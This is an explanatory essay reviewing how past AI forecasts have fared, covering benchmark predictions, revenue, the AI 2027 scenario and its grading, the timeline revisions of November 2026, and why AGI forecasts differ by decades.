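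In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 computers still couldn't hold a conversation or reliably recognise a face.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks public predictions, counts this as a miss. Hinton later said he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software did become good at spotting particular abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

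In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020, and when it opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in each car. The basic ability to drive without a human arrived closer to his date. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, but expanding to other cities took years.

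Several leaders of AI companies also made predictions for 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts three of these as misses: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that agents would join the workforce. Todd (2026) is more generous in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finding that what these leaders promised within six months generally happened within six to 18 months. For example, Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That didn't happen, but by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, and being a year late is a much smaller error than Simon's.

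### Forecasts that came too low

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. At the time, the best model scored about 7%. The median forecast was 13% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in its 2022 forecasting tournament. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, had given it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

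The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 hours from the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

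The panel was partly wrong about the present, because METR had evaluated that model in March. But its forecast also implied growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months, a doubling about every seven months, which is much slower than the recent trend. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. If late-2026 models complete half of the tasks that take a person a working week, and their success falls with task length as steeply as Mythos Preview's does, their 80% horizon is already close to eight hours.

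Another of the panel's forecasts needs a larger caveat. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 was scored on the set from the third quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out beneath the article that this set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, though together they had solved three. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, so their forecast was off by three, which is thin evidence on its own. But Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which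 makes the error look less like chance.

The largest misses concern mathematical research. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem as important as the Millennium Prize Problems. He had given a 7% chance of success by December 2027. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November 2026, though a mathematician worked on the proof with Claude. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. That forecast was not wrong, because the event did happen before 2040, but few of those experts can have expected it in 2026.

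Some people were too optimistic even here. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. Still, he was off by about a year, compared with 28 years for the researchers' median.

In 2025 Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that an analysis by the institute in July suggested AI had drawn level with superforecasters. Cowen was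 right, but Kapoor and Narayanan's doubt that AI will go far beyond trained people at forecasting is still open, since drawing level doesn't settle it.

### The pattern and its exceptions

Benchmark scores have often been higher than people forecast, while AI's effects on the world have often come later. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* contains both kinds of error. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an otherwise admiring review by one of his later co-authors, acknowledges the second error.

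A survey of 421 people that the AI Digest, a publication about AI, ran at the start of 2025 is a good test of the pattern because it fixed the questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
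| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held SWE-bench scores down, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's later audit implied that at least 16% were, so the forecasters may have overestimated the quality of the test more than the ability of the models.

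One group of forecasters can be surprised by a result that another group predicted, as happened with FrontierMath. Todd, who joined the institute's panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet models passed his figure a year early. Months before, the people in the AI Digest's survey had predicted the result almost exactly. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

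Revenue is the clearest exception among AI's effects in the world, since even these enthusiasts expected only about half of what happened. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Measured from the correct one, revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple. Forecasts were too low again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

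These results suggest that people have been too early mainly when they predicted that AI would replace whole occupations or move into public life, which requires organisations and laws to change. A company can buy a coding tool without those changes. Forecasting panels have also been more careful than celebrities about the wider economy. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and that there haven't been any. Forecasts about benchmarks and forecasts about the world therefore seem to have fared differently partly because different people made them.

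Forecasters also seem to have started underestimating AI test scores only recently. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 39 years later. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so people have not always underestimated AI at well-defined tasks. Steinhardt's 2021 forecasters were also too optimistic about one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

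Recent forecasting errors have been especially large for work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises an earlier estimate of AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks from about four times as long as on METR's tasks to around 20 times as long. Another of its estimates put the horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third as long as on METR's. OpenAI's later figures suggest a much larger gap, though the two kinds of measurement are hard to compare. In both cases, the original estimate understated how much AI's performance depends on the kind of task.

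### Which forecasts people remember

AI Forecast Ledger lists 11 forecasts, of which five had been settled by September 2026, one as a hit and four as misses. The site collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions", which are usually dramatic and have early dates, so its 80% miss rate can't be applied to AI forecasts in general.

Forecasts with early dates also get settled first. Suppose in 2024 one person predicted AGI by 2025 and another predicted it for 2060. The first forecast has already failed, while the second can fail only if AGI comes much earlier than 2060 or hasn't come by then. A list of settled forecasts will therefore contain too many failed predictions that AGI would come soon, and this will remain true for a long time.

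Luck distorts the record in the other direction. If a thousand people publish detailed scenarios, a few will be roughly right by chance, and those few will become known for their foresight. Kokotajlo's successful 2021 forecast is a reason to read his later work, but people heard about it because it succeeded. Surveys such as the institute's largely avoid this problem because they record the questions and all the answers beforehand, but somebody still chooses which results to write about. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, has some interest in finding that the sceptics were wrong, though he also publishes his own misses.

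### How "AI 2027" has done

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to grade it. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project later raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd estimates 70% to 90%.

The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the best model actually scored 74.5%. The scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion. According to Todd, it was far ahead by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario.

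The 65% figure also depends on the averaging method. It is an average over categories, used because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A simple average of the 15 would have been 75%. The time-horizon graph published with the scenario contained an error. Real progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph but at 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

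Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with real work. He calculates that it overestimates the length of research tasks that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time by more than 100 times. A hundredfold gap is nearly seven doublings, which would take a little over two years if the length doubled every four months. On OpenAI's tasks, it has been growing far more slowly than that. The forecasters can reasonably reply that they meant tasks like METR's, and Naam acknowledges that they warned of a gap between such tasks and real work. But for predicting when AI will do a researcher's job, Naam's comparison is more useful than the grade of 65%.

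### The revised dates of November 2026

Kokotajlo's own dates have moved later and then earlier. His median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 when *AI 2027* came out that April. By August it had moved to the end of 2029, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his date for a more limited milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers.

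METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland's median forecast for the AI researcher had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

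The revision was so large because METR's finding was unlikely under their model. From METR's estimates, they calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Their simpler extrapolations now give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match the new estimate, the median is February 2027. They acknowledge that they published quickly and have not established why the model was wrong, which is a good reason to doubt a date that precise.

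Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he thinks people are now revising their dates too quickly. He points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. In a model he cites, doubling that growth would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. He considers such growth very likely because a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips. Naam similarly reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

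Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made individual researchers many times as productive. The median researcher in an OpenAI survey would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this is equivalent to working about 1.3 times as fast. This estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed and comes from a different company, but it is far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

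His strongest objection is to the step from AI research to all white-collar work. An AI that excelled at improving AI might still need data from hospitals, courts and factories to excel at medicine, law or engineering. METR's report covers one company's research, so it has no bearing on how long collecting that data would take. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

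### Why present forecasts differ by decades

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace an AI company's researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "general" AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
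| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can fully take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | A majority of its panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The two dates from AI Impacts show how much the wording matters. Researchers in the same survey gave median dates 69 years apart for machines doing every task better and more cheaply and for machines taking over every occupation. That gap is three times the one between 2027 and 2050, even though a machine that can do every task could presumably take over every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks.

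On Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, "general" AI differs from the earlier milestone of "weakly general" AI partly because it requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car. Weakly general AI requires a single system to pass a type of Turing test, do well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. In early 2024, forecasters expected this milestone around 2026. The forecast has since moved about two years later, even though AI has improved enormously. One likely reason is that companies have little interest in putting one system through that particular set of tests, in which case the delay is due more to the question's requirements than to the pace of AI progress.

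Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, AGI must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as a person, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 on that condition and a 40% chance overall. The experts put the conditional chance by 2065 at 75%, or 60% overall. If the overall chance rises evenly between those two dates, it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

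Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Lifland and his colleagues define their more advanced AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as hard as the institute's standard in most respects. They still give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, whereas the institute's experts gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. The institute asked its experts in April and May, before the METR report and the Riemann proof, and some have probably changed their minds since. But a gap this wide also reflects a dispute about whether AI that speeds up its own development would soon master other kinds of work.

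The record of short-term forecasts has so far done little to settle that dispute. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. Someone can forecast next year's benchmark scores very well and still be wrong by decades about when AI will be able to do everyone's job.
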